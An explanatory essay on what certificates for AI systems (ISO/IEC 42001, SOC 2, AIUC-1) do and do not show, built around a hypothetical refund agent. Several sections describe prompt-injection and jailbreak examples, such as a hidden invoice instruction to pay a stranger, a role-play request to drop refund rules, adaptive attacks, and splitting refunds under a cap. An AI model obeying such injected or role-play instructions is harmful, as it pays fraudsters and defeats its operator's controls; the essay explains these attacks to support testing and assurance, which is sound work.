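# What a third-party certificate for an AI system can claim

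## What a certificate is and what its terms mean

A certificate for an AI system is a written statement by an issuer that a named object met stated criteria at a stated time. Certifiers have issued such statements for factories, electrical goods and IT security for decades. The practice is new for AI, and the amount of work behind the word "certified" on an AI product can vary widely.

Suppose an online shop buys a customer-service agent from a software supplier. An agent is a program that takes actions on someone's behalf as well as producing text, and this one is built on a language model. It reads customers' emails, looks up their orders and can issue refunds of up to €200 without approval. Larger refunds go to a member of staff. The supplier rents access to a large AI developer's language model and adds written instructions, connections to the order database and the payment service, the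 €200 limit, and the rule that sends larger refunds to staff. The deployed system is the model together with all these additions, as the shop runs it.

The "certified" badge on the supplier's website could mean several things. An auditor may have visited the supplier's offices to see how the company handles risk. A testing firm may have spent a week attacking the version on sale last spring. The AI developer may hold the certificate, in which case it doesn't cover the instructions, the database connection or the refund limit. Or the supplier may just have completed a checklist itself. The shop's buyer will probably take the badge to mean that nobody can trick the agent into paying out money, which none of these would show.

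### From the standard to the certificate

Most of the terms for distinguishing these cases come from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). Its *Conformity assessment* (2020), better known as ISO/IEC 17000, uses "conformity assessment" for any demonstration that an object meets specified requirements. Certification is one type of conformity assessment and normally involves a chain of four things.

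The first link is a standard or other published document that sets the criteria. One criterion for the refund agent might be that it never pays out more than €200 without a person's approval. Criteria can also be much vaguer. ISO's *Conformity assessment* (2025), a draft of new guidelines for certification schemes, allows requirements as general as "safe to use", although it recommends stating them as results, with limiting values and tolerances.

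A scheme is the set of rules for one kind of certificate. It defines which objects the certificate covers, which requirements apply to them and how the examination proceeds. It can also fix how long a certificate lasts and when the issuer must withdraw it. Under a loose scheme, the certifier chooses the examination activities, so two certificates with the same name may rest on quite different work. A very detailed scheme gives more consistent results, but it covers few objects and is slow to improve.

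The certifier then examines the object, reviews what it found, decides, and issues the statement. An accreditation body may check that the certifier is competent, impartial and consistent. Accreditors go through a certifier's records and also accompany its auditors on visits to watch them work, according to *Self-Certification Is Not a Real Thing* (2017), Denise Robitaille's column for the International Accreditation Forum (IAF), then the global association of accreditation bodies. Accreditation covers specific activities, so a firm accredited to audit quality management has not thereby shown that it can judge an AI agent.

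ISO writes standards but, as it explains on its website, does not certify anyone. A company's "ISO certificate" comes from another body and attests conformity with an ISO standard.

### Who may call it certification

ISO/IEC 17000 classifies assessments by who carries them out. A first-party assessment is carried out by the provider of the object, here the software supplier. A second-party assessment is carried out by someone with a user's interest in the object, such as the shop. A third-party assessment is carried out by someone who is independent of the provider and has no user interest in the object. Only third-party attestation counts as certification. A supplier's attestation of its own product is called a "declaration" (or "self-declaration"), and ISO has no term for an attestation by the shop.

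An assessment by a hired consultant who works on the supplier's behalf and under its control is still a first-party assessment. ISO's examples of second parties include consumer organisations and regulators that protect consumers, since they represent users' interests.

"Self-certification" is therefore a contradiction in terms, as Robitaille complained in 2017. She objected less to companies that declare their own conformity, because they are honest about who made the declaration, even though it carries less weight than a certificate.

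Whether a certifier must have accreditation is less settled. Susanne Kuch and Raoul Kirmes, who work at Germany's national accreditation body, hold in *AI Certification* that only an accredited third party may certify. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Artificial Intelligence Certification* (2024), from a working group of academics and companies, says that a certifier will "typically" need accreditation to be legitimate. The definition in ISO/IEC 17000 doesn't require accreditation, and ISO tells buyers that it is not compulsory and that a certifier without it is not necessarily disreputable. An unaccredited certificate for the refund agent would therefore still be a certificate, but the shop would have only the certifier's own word that the certifier is competent.

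Even an accredited certificate is not a warranty. Under ISO/IEC 17000, the statement conveys assurance, but that assurance does not by itself give the holder or the reader any contractual or legal guarantee. If the agent pays a fraudster, the shop's claim for the money depends on its contract with the supplier.

### What the certificate is about, and what it rests on

ISO's list of possible objects is long: products, processes, services, data, persons, organisations and more. For AI, three matter most.

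One thing a certificate can cover is a management system, the policies, roles and procedures by which an organisation runs an activity. ISO/IEC 42001 is the standard for AI management systems. A certificate of this type for the supplier would concern matters such as who approves a new version of the agent and what happens after a complaint, but not directly whether the agent can be fooled.

A certificate can also cover a product or system, such as a particular version of an agent with a given set of tools and refund limit. AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, falls into this category.

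The third possible object is a single claim, which ISO lists alongside the others. The supplier might claim that testers sent the agent 500 hostile emails in March and that none led to a refund above €200. An assessor could check that claim without judging the supplier's management or the agent in general. ISO/IEC 17000 defines two ways to check a claim. Verification confirms that a claim about past events or existing results is true. Validation confirms only that a claim about an intended future use is plausible, which is a weaker finding. The claim about the March test can be verified, but a claim that the agent is suitable for handling refunds next year can at best be validated.

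An assessor can gather evidence for any of these by reading documents or testing behaviour. For the refund agent, the assessor could read the supplier's refund policy, design documents and record of staff approvals, or send the agent emails and watch what reaches the payment service.

Much of the evidence for a product certificate can come from documents, as it can for a management-system certificate. Where the European Union's AI Act requires an outside body to assess a particular high-risk AI system, Kuch and Kirmes explain, the procedure includes an audit of the provider's quality management and an inspection of the system's technical documentation. They also found that testers lacked agreed methods for assessing behaviour, since no standard specified how to measure an AI model's robustness or what threshold would make a model "robust". Testers in that position have to choose a procedure,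 and readers need to know which one they chose to understand what a pass means.

Going from a test to a certificate takes a further step. Under ISO's draft guidelines, a statement in a test report about meeting the requirements applies only to the items tested, while the certificate can cover the entire object. Somebody has to decide that the sample supports the conclusion about the whole. That decision is fairly easy to justify for electric kettles from one production line, but much harder for an agent that accepts any email from anyone. The vocabulary of attacks exists largely to describe how far the conclusion extends beyond what was tested.

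### The vocabulary of attacks

Prompt injections and jailbreaks are two kinds of attack that come up often. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) distinguishes them by who the attacker is. In a prompt injection, a third party plants instructions in data that the agent will process. In a jailbreak, the user tries to get the model past its own safeguards. For the refund agent, an injection might be a line of white text in an emailed invoice, containing an instruction to refund a stranger's order to a new card. In a jailbreak, a customer might claim to be a test engineer and ask the agent to play a version of itself that has no refund rules.

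*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, explains that agents generally combine the developer's trusted instructions and outside data into one input. Injection works because nothing in that input firmly separates what the agent should obey from what it should only read.

The meaning of "prompt injection" varies. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, NIST's glossary of attacks (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), also applies the term to attacks by the user, which it calls "direct", and calls attacks by third parties "indirect". The distinction is less clear for the refund agent, because a customer's email is both a request from a user and a piece of outside data. "Tested against prompt injection" is therefore incomplete without saying who was attacking and through what channel.

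That information belongs in the threat model, which states what an attacker is assumed to want, know, be able to do and be able to spend. Vassilev and colleagues distinguish, for instance, attackers who can only send queries from those who can alter the documents a system reads, and attackers with full knowledge of the model from those with almost none. The attacker's goal matters just as much. If the payment service itself enforces the €200 limit, no email can lift it. Every attack would then fail in a test whose attackers only tried to exceed the limit, but the test would miss a fraudster who asks for ten refunds of €190.

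An attack family is a group of attacks that use the same method. Jailbreak families include role-play and encoding the request, for example in base64, to get it past the model's safety training. Different authors group attacks differently, so a result reported by family needs to come with the list of families and, ideally, a list of what the testers left out. *Gate AI* (2026), a benchmark report on a security product, provides both lists. Its omissions include attacks hidden in images, voice attacks, attacks spread over several turns of a conversation, and attackers who probe the detector before they write their text.

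The attack success rate is the share of attempts, or of attacked tasks, in which the attacker reached the goal. These two measures can give very different numbers. If each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of working, and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 works is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. Real attempts do not follow this formula so neatly. CAISI ran five hijacking tasks against an agent with a 2024 model and got an average success rate of 57 per cent on single attempts, and of 80 per cent when it made 25 attempts at each. If every attempt had been independent with a 57 per cent chance of working, nearly every task would have succeeded at least once in 25 attempts, so some cases must have been far harder than others. The second figure is the relevant one for an attacker who can send the shop as many emails as he likes.

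In an adaptive attack, the attacker learns from failed attempts and adjusts the attack to the particular defence, rather than using a fixed list of attack texts written beforehand. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes the usual set-up, in which the attacker may query the defended system and refine the attack before the evaluation. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) adds that the attacker should be willing to devote considerable resources to the attack.

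*BrowseSafe++* (2026), a benchmark of injections against agents that browse the web, shows how much an attack success rate depends on these definitions. Its original, fixed injections succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on 0.49 per cent of 1,024 tasks. When the attacker could revise the injected text, with up to 64 attempts per task, the figure was 65.23 per cent. Both are correct attack success rates for the same model on the same tasks, and a supplier could print either one on a certificate. In November 2026, Kurakin and colleagues reported that adaptive injections still worked on newer models that had looked robust on public benchmarks.

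### Five questions for any certificate

With these terms, the shop's buyer can ask what the badge is based on. A certificate may not answer all of the following questions.

- **What was examined?** ISO's term for the answer is the scope. For the refund agent it would name the version, the underlying model, the instructions, the tools and the refund limit, or else say that the object was the supplier's management system and none of these.
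- **Against which criteria?** The name and edition of a standard are a start. If the criteria include a test, the reader also needs the pass mark.
- **By whom?** This means which party the assessor was, and whether any accreditation it holds is for this kind of work.
- **On what evidence?** Documents, tests or both. For tests, the threat model, the attack families, the number of attempts, whether the attackers could adapt, and what the success rate is a share of.
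- **When, and until when?** Vassilev and colleagues caution that an evaluation measures a model's vulnerabilities "at a particular moment in time". A certificate may carry an expiry date, or the issuer may keep it valid by repeating some of the checks, which ISO calls surveillance. The draft guidelines also want a scheme to set out how far the object can change before it needs a new assessment. The refund agent could reach that point without the shop noticing anything, on the day the AI developer replaces the model underneath it.

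## The case for certifying the organisation

A test result applies only to the version that the testers attacked. The supplier of the refund agent may rewrite the agent's instructions on Monday and add a tool on Thursday, and the underlying model may change too. In November 2026 the law firm Polsinelli advised US banks that an existing vendor can switch models or introduce agents under a contract that predates both, according to PYMNTS's *OCC Brings Agentic AI Into Bank Examinations*.

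If each certificate covered one version, a supplier with weekly releases would need 52 a year. Its processes for approving releases, looking for new risks and handling complaints may stay the same for years, so they seem better to certify. A test in March also can't include an attack invented in June, but the supplier can employ someone to keep track of new attacks and decide how to respond. And one audit can cover many products. Salesforce's *ISO 42001:2023* certificate, for example, covers the company's AI platform, its Agentforce agents and the AI features in Slack.

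Bank supervisors have reasoned similarly. On 4 November 2026 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, gave its examiners a framework for reviewing banks' use of generative AI and agents. According to National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* (2026), examiners consider what each system may do, who is accountable for it, how the bank would suspend it and whether the bank tests its controls. The framework therefore supports examining the organisation, but not only the organisation.

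### What ISO/IEC 42001 requires

ISO/IEC 42001, the 2023 standard for AI management systems, turns this idea into requirements. A company first defines the scope of its management system, meaning the activities and AI systems it will cover and the company's role in each. The refund agent's supplier, for example, provides an AI system and is also a customer of the AI developer whose model it rents.

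Management then adopts an AI policy, sets objectives and assigns responsibilities. The company assesses the risks of its AI systems, including their effects on people outside it, and decides how to treat each risk. Suppose the supplier sees that a fraudster could split a large refund into ten small ones. It might limit the number of refunds per customer, send the third request to a member of staff, or accept the risk and record why.

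The company compares its own measures with the controls listed in an annex to the standard. It records the outcome in a "statement of applicability", which lists the controls it applies and gives its reasons for leaving out others. It then has to run the system it has designed, which includes monitoring whether the measures work, auditing itself, reporting the results to management and correcting what has gone wrong.

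The standard sets no maximum success rate for attacks. Each company decides how much risk it will accept, so two suppliers with very different tolerances for fraud could both conform.

### The audit

A second standard, ISO/IEC 42006 (2025), sets out how certifiers should audit against the first. It adds to ISO/IEC 17021-1, which governs certifiers of all management systems. NABCB, India's accreditation board, lists both standards clause by clause in the checklist it uses for certifiers seeking accreditation, the *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report*.

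The company proposes the scope, but the certifier has to make sure it includes all significant processes and risks relevant to the AI system. The supplier could leave its internal recruitment software out of a certificate for customer-service agents, but it could not ignore the rented model. Even where an external service is outside the scope, the company's risk assessment has to cover the connection to it.

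The first audit has two stages. In stage 1 the auditors read the company's AI policy, risk assessment and planned measures. The certifier uses their report to decide whether the company is ready for stage 2. In stage 2 the auditors must evaluate whether the management system works and confirm that the company follows "its own policies, objectives and procedures". For the refund agent, an auditor might pick five of last year's fifty releases and ask to see who approved each one.

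NABCB's minimum audit methods are interviews, observation of activities, and review of documents and records. Auditors may do more, but the list doesn't require them to test the agent by sending it hostile emails. They work from samples and must include a disclaimer about this in their report. Companies may ask to withhold confidential material such as source code. The certifier then judges whether it can audit properly without that material, and must not proceed if it can't.

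When auditors find a serious failure to meet the standard, the company has to correct it, and the certifier has to verify the correction before granting the certificate. For a minor failure, an acceptable plan to correct it is enough. People who did not take part in the audit decide whether to grant the certificate.

The certificate normally lasts three years, with surveillance audits in the first and second years and a full recertification audit in the third. A surveillance audit can be narrower than the original, but it always covers complaints, changes, the company's internal audits and the repair of earlier failures. Between audits, the company must promptly report anything that may affect its ability to meet the standard. The examples given include changes of ownership, key staff, sites, scope and major processes, but not a new model. This follows from the argument for certifying organisations,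 since putting a new model through the approved procedure doesn't change the procedure. It also means that a supplier with weekly releases may ship about fifty versions between audits.

### Who may do the auditing

ISO/IEC 42006 is fairly strict about conflicts of interest. A certifier may not advise its ISO/IEC 42001 clients on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk, and it may not carry out their internal audits or recommend particular solutions. It may not outsource the certification audit either.

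The demands on experience are more modest. Each auditor needs four years of practical work in information technology or data protection, at least one year of work related to AI systems, 24 hours of relevant training and some previous auditing. A team leader should have taken part in at least three ISO/IEC 42001 audits. Because that standard is so new, three audits under ISO/IEC 27001, the older information security standard, can substitute until the end of 2027. An auditor with this background should be able to tell whether a company follows its release procedure, but one year of work with AI is little preparation for judging whether the procedure would catch a new kind of prompt injection.

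The certifier must also carry insurance or an equivalent. According to a note in the standard, this concerns damage from a breach of organisational obligations under ISO/IEC 42001, not product liability, so the shop shouldn't rely on it to cover stolen refunds.

### The scope of a real certificate

ServiceNow, a business-software company that sells AI agents, gave the scope of its certificate in a footnote to its announcement. The scope is "limited to the Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) supporting ServiceNow AI", a product family that includes "agents, tools, and utilities that leverage internally developed and third-party AI models". The company holds the certificate "in the role of an AI producer and AI provider", in accordance with version 1.0 of a statement of applicability dated 22 August 2025.

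As worded, the certificate covers ServiceNow's management system, and the agents are among the things that system supports. A quick reader may mistake this for an auditor's approval of the agents. Likewise, the certificate covers how ServiceNow manages its use of third-party models, not the models themselves. To find out which controls the auditors considered, a buyer would need the statement of applicability.

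ISO/IEC 42006 requires every certificate to include the version of that statement and a notice that the certificate does not authorise labelling products, processes or services. The refund agent's supplier could therefore announce that its management system is certified, but could not label the agent "certified".

Anthropic (2025), the developer of the Claude models, gave a fuller description when it announced its own accredited certificate, from the certifier Schellman. It listed policies for development and deployment, testing and monitoring, information for users, and defined roles and oversight. The announcement includes testing as an activity the company carries out but gives no test results, and a management-system certificate does not require any.

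### The SOC 2 report

Software buyers, especially those buying from American suppliers, often receive a SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls) report as well, or instead. In it, a licensed accountant gives an opinion on a company's controls in one or more of five areas: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. The American Institute of CPAs (AICPA), the accountants' professional body, sets the criteria.

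SOC 2 reports come in two types. A Type 1 report covers the design of controls on one date. A Type 2 report also covers whether the controls worked over a past period, so buyers generally learn more from it. The length of that period varies. Fragment's *System and Organization Controls Report (SOC 2® Type 2)* (2025) covers three months of a financial-software company's operations, and the report from OneTrust (2025), which sells compliance software, covers twelve.

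Most companies restrict these reports to customers and other specified readers, but METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has put one online. METR's *System and Organization Controls Report (SOC 2® Type 1)* (2025) covers the security of the platform METR uses to run its evaluations. The accountants signed it on 16 December 2025, and their opinion is about the design of the controls on 1 August. They did not examine the controls at Amazon Web Services, which hosts the platform. They concluded that the design was suitable if Amazon carried out its share of the controls and METR's own controls worked. A supplier's report could likewise leave out a language model that the supplier rents from another company.

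Every report of this kind has a standard paragraph headed "Inherent Limitations". In METR's, the accountants warn that people make mistakes and get round controls, and that controls "may become inadequate because of changes in conditions". The Type 2 version, as in the report on the software company OneMeta, adds that controls "may not always operate effectively". These warnings are routine, but they bear on the argument from stability because organisations change too. They lose key staff, buy other companies and stop following procedures they followed during the audit. The case for certifying organisations requires only that they change more slowly than an AI agent does, which they probably do.

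A company may display the SOC logo for twelve months after the date of its report, according to a notice in Iterative's *A Type 2 Independent Service Auditor's Report on Controls Relevant To Security* (2024). If the report covered a full year, some of the evidence behind the logo will be more than two years old by the end of those twelve months. The report also may not cover everything the company sells. OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026) lists which products each audit covers, and a buyer should ask any supplier for the equivalent.

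The criteria are also older than most of the systems that companies now use them for. METR's accountants applied criteria from 2017, with guidance revised in 2022. *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update* (Umesh, 2026) describes a new edition that the AICPA proposed in October 2026. The new edition would reorganise the criteria and add "points of focus" on AI governance, model monitoring, prompt manipulation, data poisoning (corrupting the data a model learns from), training data, disclosure of AI-generated output and automated decisions. Comments are open until 15 January 2027. If the AICPA approves the draft, it will apply to engagements that start on or after 31 December 2027, although accountants may adopt it earlier.

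Points of focus illustrate what a criterion involves and are not separate requirements. Under the new edition, an accountant would have good reason to ask how the refund agent's supplier guards against manipulated prompts, but the accountant's opinion would still cover the supplier's controls, not a measured attack success rate. A second proposal, issued in November, concerns how companies describe their systems in SOC 2 reports, according to O'Bannon (2026) in *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria*. The AICPA is also piloting a separate certification for AI systems and agents with the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company and expects a full launch in early 2027, the Journal of Accountancy reports.

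### What Crypto.com announced

On 16 February the cryptocurrency exchange Crypto.com announced its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in a press release, *Crypto.com Becomes First Digital Asset Platform to Achieve ISO/IEC 42001:2023 Certification* (2026). Jason Lau, its chief information security officer, said the certificate was a testament to the company's "continued commitment to ensuring that every AI system we develop and deploy is secure".

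In that sentence, Lau claimed a commitment to ensuring that every AI system is secure and offered the certificate as evidence of that commitment, though readers could easily take him to mean that the certificate itself ensures security. An audit can support his claim, since a company that pays for auditors, assigns responsibilities and submits to yearly visits has shown some commitment. The company aims to secure every AI system, but nothing in the audit procedure establishes that every system is covered or that the systems are secure. The auditors check a sample within the certificate's scope, and they need not test how any system behaves under attack.

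Elsewhere in the release, the company wrote that certification "ensures that an organization manages the risks associated with AI". That is closer to what the standard examines, but "ensures" is still too strong for a sampled audit, and a company can manage a risk by accepting it. The release doesn't name the certifier or state the certificate's scope, so a reader can't tell which of Crypto.com's AI systems the management system covers. KuCoin, another exchange, was more exact in August 2026, when it announced that its certificate covers "the AI management system and the organizational functions that support it".

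Certifiers have to police such statements. Under the rules in NABCB's checklist, a certified company may not use its certificate to imply that the certifier has certified a product or service. The stronger claim, that the certificate makes every system secure, would probably break that rule. Lau's sentence probably doesn't, although many readers will take the same message from it.

### Who has to act when a system fails

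The certificate still has some value to the shop. Suppose that on a Saturday night a fraudster discovers that the refund agent will pay €190 as often as he asks. Someone has to notice, someone needs the authority to switch the agent off, and someone has to tell the shop. Even a good report of last spring's attack tests would not help with any of this.

A management-system audit does cover these matters. ISO/IEC 42001 requires the supplier to assign responsibilities and correct failures, and auditors return each year to review complaints and how the supplier handled them. ISO/IEC 42006 requires audit teams to be able to trace signs of incidents that seriously harmed people back to the relevant part of the management system. Similarly, PYMNTS reports that Polsinelli advises banks to start by documenting what an AI tool may do, what customer data it can reach and who can shut it down.

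There have been allegations of fabricated SOC 2 and ISO reports, but if the audit was genuine, the certificate is reasonable evidence that somebody at the supplier is responsible for the agent and that the supplier has a procedure for an incident on a Saturday night. The shop still has to get a name, a telephone number and a guaranteed response within the hour into its contract, because the certificate doesn't provide them. The certificate also doesn't show how often the procedure will be needed. A supplier could follow its incident plan perfectly every weekend while the agent went on paying fraudsters, and only an examination of the agent itself would have shown the shop beforehand how easy it was to fool.

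## The case for attacking one system and certifying the result

Suppose two suppliers each offer the shop a refund agent. Both have an AI policy, a named owner for every risk and a record of every release, and both say that their agent can't refund more than €200 without a member of staff. In the first supplier's system, the payment service rejects any larger amount. The second supplier only states the limit in the agent's written instructions, and a customer who poses as a test engineer can sometimes get the agent to exceed it. The two companies' policies could be identical, but a tester who sent both agents a few hundred hostile emails would probably find the difference on the first day.

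Buyers who want to know how an agent behaves under attack therefore need somebody to attack it. Chris Roe, a partner at the American accounting firm Sensiba, says that companies now ask their AI suppliers "questions that policies alone cannot settle". Sensiba also audits against ISO/IEC 42001, which it thinks does its own job well but doesn't measure whether a particular agent's safeguards work, or how badly the agent fails when they don't. Severity matters to the shop because an agent that occasionally overpays by €10 may have the same failure rate as one that occasionally pays out €5,000.

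Asking the agent for its reasons is no substitute. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, but that reasoning may not match the steps they took, according to *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), the start-up behind the AIUC-1 standard, wrote it in July 2026 in response to a consultation by the Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that monitors the financial system. AIUC recommends relying on records of what the agent did, such as the documents it retrieved, its tool calls and their results. For the refund agent, the payment service's log is better evidence than any explanation the agent gives.

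Attacking the underlying model isn't enough either. AIUC argues that an assessment of the model alone can't establish whether the configured system is under control. Its list of what an assessment may need to cover includes prompts, tools, credentials, transaction limits and the points where a person has to approve something. These additions to the model provide most of the protection for the shop's money.

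A large bank could do all this testing itself. An online shop probably has neither the staff nor the supplier's permission, and if the supplier has 300 customers, it makes little sense for each of them to repeat the same attacks. In *What is AIUC-1 and why it matters for enterprise AI trust*, Limebear, who writes for the AI voice company ElevenLabs, compares AIUC-1 with PCI DSS, the security standard for card payments. The article argues that independent standards let businesses adopt payment systems and cloud services without lengthy checks of their own.

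### What AIUC-1 asks for

AIUC, which launched the standard in 2025, also runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance for AI agents. The release of 15 July 2026 has 51 requirements in force: 15 on accountability, 12 on safety, 10 on security, 8 on data and privacy, 4 on reliability and 2 on harm to society. A few are optional, including one for a system that flags high-risk outputs for human review.

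Many of AIUC-1's 51 requirements would fit into a management-system audit. For example, the supplier has to write a plan for security breaches, put someone in charge of approving changes, and check the companies whose models it rents. An AIUC-1 audit therefore also covers part of the shop's Saturday-night problem.

Six requirements call for tests by outside experts. For each one, the table gives an example of what a tester might try on the refund agent.

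| Requirement | Subject of the test | Possible attempt on the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| B001 | Resistance to hostile inputs, including prompt injection | An invoice with a hidden instruction to pay a stranger |
| C010 | Harmful outputs, such as angry replies, bias or deception | A stream of insults meant to provoke one in return |
| C011 | Outputs outside the agent's purpose | A request for medical advice |
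| C012 | Other serious risks on the company's own list | A series of refunds just under the limit |
| D002 | Hallucinations, meaning invented statements | A question about a returns policy that doesn't exist |
| D004 | Tool calls | A request to open another customer's order |

Six out of 51 is a small share, although counting requirements doesn't measure the effort behind each. Certification involves thousands of hostile scenarios drawn from real incidents, according to Schellman (2026), the first firm that AIUC authorised to audit against the standard. But the certificate also covers risks that may not have been tested with attacks. Two requirements address harm to society from cyberattacks and catastrophic misuse, such as help with biological weapons. Under both, the company must "implement or document" guardrails, so a document may be enough. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent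 Certification*, the security executive Lenny Zeltser advises buyers to check what testing supports the safety and society requirements, because documentation alone can satisfy some of them.

AIUC breaks each requirement into controls, which it divides into "shoulds" and "mays". Its submission to the FSB illustrates them with a case much like the shop's, in which an agent attempts an unauthorised refund. The auditor would look for settings that restrict the agent to approved tools, limits on the rate or size of transactions, and records of tool calls. A tester would then try to make the agent act outside its authority.

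The scheme makes human approval for sensitive actions optional (a "may"), so a supplier could presumably earn the certificate without the rule that sends large refunds to staff, provided its other controls were good enough. Rate limits and transaction caps are recommended (a "should"). They could stop the fraudster who asks for ten refunds of €190, but only if the supplier has capped the total per customer, which a tester can check by asking for ten refunds.

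The six testing requirements set no maximum attack success rate. Under the July release, the company and its assessors base the scope and methods of most of these tests on the company's own list of risks. In AIUC's refund example, the report records the acceptance criteria, so a reader would have to look there for the pass mark. AIUC-1 therefore leaves companies some of the same freedom as ISO/IEC 42001, but under AIUC-1 somebody has measured the behaviour, and the report should contain a result to compare with the company's threshold.

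### From scoping to renewal

The process typically takes four to eight weeks, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association that helped develop the standard.

1. The company settles the scope with its auditor. They define the product or agent, go through its architecture and agree what evidence the company must provide, as Sensiba describes the step. A company with several agents typically starts with the riskiest.
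2. AIUC looks for gaps. Its staff gather policies, technical documents and testing procedures, prepare the technical environment, and help the company fix what is missing.
3. AIUC attacks the agent.
4. An auditor accredited by AIUC examines the controls and writes a report.
5. AIUC reviews the material and issues the certificate.
6. AIUC repeats its tests at least every three months. The certificate lasts twelve months, as Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*, a guide from the maker of a certified customer-service agent, explains. After that the company needs a new audit.

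The auditor does more than read policies. When Sensiba (2026) announced its full accreditation in November, it described reviewing production code, configuration and logs. An auditor who reads the refund agent's configuration can see whether the €200 limit is in the payment service or in the prompt. The tests then show how much the limit's location matters in practice. It makes sense to do both because some faults are easier to find by reading and others by attacking.

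Accreditation has a narrower meaning here than for ISO/IEC 42001, whose certifiers can get accredited by a body that neither wrote the standard nor issues the certificates. AIUC accredits the auditors itself. It does watch auditors at work. For example, it observed Sensiba's audit of Cresta, which sells AI for customer service, before granting the firm full accreditation.

The quarterly tests answer part of the objection that a test result soon goes out of date. A supplier with weekly releases ships about 13 versions between rounds of tests, and about fifty between the yearly audits of a management system. AIUC may never have attacked those 13 versions, but if a change in April makes the agent easier to fool, the July tests have a fair chance of exposing it. A management-system auditor might find only that the right person had approved the change.

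AIUC also revises the standard every quarter. Its update for the first quarter of 2026 merged the requirement to document approvals for system changes into the one on accountability, and the requirement to share transparency reports into a broader one on transparency. Frequent revision lets AIUC respond to new attacks much faster than a standards body could, but two companies certified six months apart may have met different criteria. AIUC advises financial institutions to record which version of the criteria an assessment used. Buyers should look for the same information on the certificate.

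In October 2026 AIUC partnered with the AICPA, the accountants' body behind SOC 2, on a joint certification that combines SOC 2 and AIUC-1 (The Professions Cloud, *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)*, 2026). The partners call it the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, 2026). The combination makes sense because a SOC 2 report covers the company's controls and AIUC-1 adds tests of the agent. The AICPA's name may help AIUC most with buyers who have never heard of a standard launched in 2025, but it doesn't make the attacks used in testing any harder.

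### What the certificate is supposed to mean

In its submission to the FSB, AIUC asked the board not to treat "certification" and "assurance" as synonyms. Certification, in AIUC's words, ordinarily indicates "conformity with specified criteria". Deployment-specific assurance assesses whether the controls for one defined use, in one operating environment, are well designed and working. AIUC added that neither term should imply a guarantee of safety, and that neither relieves the institution of responsibility for what it deploys.

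In the shop's case, the supplier's certificate would mean that its agent met the AIUC-1 criteria. A separate assessment would have to determine whether the agent is under control in this shop, with its order database and refund rules. AIUC wanted the FSB to state that a provider's certificates can inform a buyer's checks but don't by themselves show that a particular use is properly configured and controlled. The buyer, not the assessor, then decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

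Certified companies describe the certificate differently. Fieldguide (2026), which sells AI agents to audit and advisory firms, announced in May that its certification "validates that Fieldguide's AI agents operate safely" in its customers' high-stakes work. This claim goes beyond conformity with criteria to how the agents behave in many firms' environments. AIUC told the FSB that a provider's certificate can't establish this by itself.

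Fieldguide's press release quotes AIUC's co-founder Rajiv Dattani, who said that auditors can now "confidently certify AI agents are safe to deploy for enterprises". Eleven weeks later, AIUC sent the FSB its submission, which lists Dattani as a contributor. "Safe to deploy" could charitably mean "safe enough for an ordinary business to consider". *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*, by BSI, a British certifier that carries out the controls audit, is close to this reading. It says the certificate helps companies demonstrate that their agents are "safe, secure, and reliable enough" for real use. But how much is enough depends on the use. A large retailer might accept an agent that loses €500 a month to fraud, while the same loss might ruin a small one.

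Fieldguide's *What AIUC-1 Certification Means for AI in Audit*, written for its customers, makes the more defensible claim that AIUC-1 "tests the agent directly against attempts to manipulate it". This describes the testing without promising how the agent will behave, and it still gives a buyer information that an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate doesn't.

### Who chooses what the testers attack

Zeltser's main objection to the scope is that the supplier defines it. He writes that AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", so the supplier decides what counts as one and which of its agents to certify. The supplier also chooses which tools, data flows and deployment context the audit covers.

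The refund agent's supplier could use this freedom to certify a version that answers questions about orders but can't issue refunds, and then sell the version that can. It might also leave out the connection to the order database, or certify its most cautious product and put the badge on a web page that advertises all of them. Each certificate could be accurate about the system the testers attacked, but the shop could still be running a different one.

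AIUC has answered some of this. In July it proposed to the FSB defining an AI agent as software that pursues a goal set from outside and can choose and carry out actions with some autonomy. It separately defined an "agentic system", which includes the prompts, data, tools, permissions, human oversight and environment around the agent. Under AIUC's scoping method, the system's capabilities, architecture and deployment context help determine which requirements apply. A supplier that includes the refund tool should therefore find it hard to avoid the requirements on tool calls.

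This gives the supplier less say in how assessors treat a system once it is in scope, but the supplier still chooses the system. The Cloud Security Alliance describes starting with the riskiest agent as the usual practice, but that description doesn't oblige anyone to do so. An ISO/IEC 42001 certifier, by comparison, must make sure that the scope leaves out nothing significant.

A supplier has to limit the scope somehow, and can honestly choose a narrow one. A company with forty agents can't have all of them attacked at once, and a precise certificate for one is more useful than a vague one for all forty. The objection is strongest when the buyer can't see what the supplier chose. Zeltser therefore tells buyers to find out which agent, tools, model versions and data flows the audit covered. He warns that if the answer is just "the agent", the certificate usually won't cover what the buyer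 uses.

### What a buyer can find out about the attacks

The case for this kind of certificate depends on the tests, so a buyer would want to know which kinds of attack the testers tried and how often each succeeded. Fieldguide's announcement lists four broad areas (data protection, operational boundaries, attack resistance and error prevention) and repeats the figure of "thousands" of scenarios, but it includes neither of those details. Sensiba's account of AIUC-1 also cites thousands of hostile prompts without a breakdown.

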